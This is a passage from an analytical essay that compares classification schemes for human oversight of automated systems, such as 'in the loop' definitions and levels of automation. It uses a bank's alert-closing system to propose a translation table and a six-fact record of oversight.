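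*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the loop concept helped with simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful now that military systems have become more complex. The alert queue supports the narrower conclusion that the loop terms describe the handling of one alert well enough, but not the handling of 10,000 alerts that take different paths.

Schemes also disagree about whether oversight varies by degree or in kind. Parasuraman and colleagues rank levels of automation by degree, while Baum and Laux treat the step from approval to veto as a change in kind. Under either approach, the system's classification stays the same when the new threshold cuts the analysts' share from 4 to 1 per cent. Nobody's causal role changes, and the levels of automation rank a person's authority over a single task, not how many tasks the person sees.

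Another cause is the gap between design and actual use. SAE's levels depend on the manufacturer's intent, while CSET's coders ask what was happening at the time of an incident. A setting can also change the class, as with Aegis. Singh (2025) cites Patriot, another US air-defence system, which fires only with an operator's authorisation in semi-automatic mode but by default in automatic mode.

Definitions of "in the loop" also differ on whether a person must actually intervene or only be able to. The EU expert group required only the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which presented the group's guidelines, defined the term as the intervention itself. datos.gob.es (2026), a Spanish government site, defines it as a person validating or correcting the output before the system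 acts. If the bank added a "hold" button to every closure and nobody ever pressed it, the system would have a human in the loop under the group's definition but not under the other two.

Capability and permission are also easy to confuse. The bank's software could close all 10,000 alerts, but the bank lets it close only 9,600. ISO/IEC 22989 mostly describes what software can do, while the OECD's levels describe what happens without a person's consent. Raising the threshold gives the software more permission without making it more capable, so its classification wouldn't change under a scheme that measures only capability.

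People often benefit from the label they choose. The bank can tell its regulator that it has a human in the loop, which is true of the 400 alerts, and tell investors that its system is fully autonomous, which is true of the 9,600. It doesn't have to lie to either, so better definitions alone won't solve this problem. Someone also has to require the bank to say which alerts the label covers.

### A translation table

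One possible remedy is a table that converts each scheme's labels into the others'. It works best if it starts from what happens to a single alert:

| What happens to one alert | 1978 scale | OECD | CSET | Singapore | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst reads a recommendation and decides | 3 | No autonomy | 3 | In | In |
| The system closes it once an analyst approves | 5 | Low | 3 | In | In |
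| The system closes it after an hour unless a watching analyst objects | 6 | Medium | 2 | On | On, synchronous |
| The system closes it, and staff may check it later | 7–9 | High | 1 | Unclear | On, asynchronous |
| The system closes it, and nobody checks | 7–9 | High | 1 | Out, if nobody can override | On only if someone set limits beforehand |

Anyone who knows what happens to the alert can determine most of the labels, but converting one label into another is less reliable. An OECD rating of "medium" matches one row, but "high" matches two, so a researcher who has only a "high" rating can't tell whether anyone checks the closures. Singapore's "in the loop" and CSET's level 3 also match two rows each.

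Some arrangements don't fit the table at all. Suppose the bank held its closures for a week and released them only after staff had reviewed the batch. Baum and Laux call release after batch review synchronous oversight "with latency", a form of on-the-loop oversight. But they also say that a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop, and this release looks like such a sign-off. Someone translating between the schemes would have to ask whether the batch goes out by default if staff do nothing.

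The table is still useful for reading old documents and for warning people that two labels differ. Its weakness is that the first column contains most of the information, and most organisations record only a label from one of the others.

### A short record of facts

The alternative is to record the facts and let each reader apply a label. Six facts cover most of what the schemes need:

| Fact | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
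|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The system closes 9,600 alerts; analysts decide 400 | The system closes 9,900; analysts decide 100 |
| When people review | Analysts before closure; checkers a week after | No change |
| On what share | 4% before closure, 4.96% in all | 1% before closure, 1.99% in all |
| With what power to stop | Analysts decide their own alerts; checkers can reopen others; managers can switch the system off | No change |
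| Checked by whom | Risk team, outside auditor, regulator | No change |
| Under what duty | Statute for monitoring; bank policy for the threshold and checks | No change |

Unlike any of the labels, this record shows the change of threshold, which appears in two of its six lines. A reader can also use it to work out most of the labels that describe a person's role, including the OECD's, CSET's and Baum and Laux's. To rate the software's capability or assign the audit an assurance level, a regulator would also have to ask how the software works and what access the auditor had.

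The main danger is that a bank will overstate its oversight when it fills in the record. "Reviewed" could mean that an analyst spent an hour on an alert or opened it and clicked "close". The EDPS checklist suggests ways to make the entries harder to inflate, including logging every override, documenting how often reviewers agree with each other, and giving operators formal authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends checking a stated share of decision logs, such as 10 per cent, across different kinds of outcome. The bank's checks fall short of both recommendations, since staff sample 1 per cent of the system's closures and none of the analysts' decisions.

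Even an accurate record describes how oversight is arranged, not what it achieves. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reserves the word "effective" for involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and the six lines don't establish that impact. The bank could add the results of planted-error tests, but it should put them on a separate line with the date and the number of alerts tested. Otherwise, a good result from last year could make this month's lower coverage look safe.

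The record would also have to pass the test Aiken applied to labels. A regulator could have two examiners fill in the six lines from the same month's logs, then compare their answers. The examiners should easily agree on the number of alerts closed, but they might disagree on whether a checker who can reopen an alert after the money has left the country has any power to stop the money from leaving.
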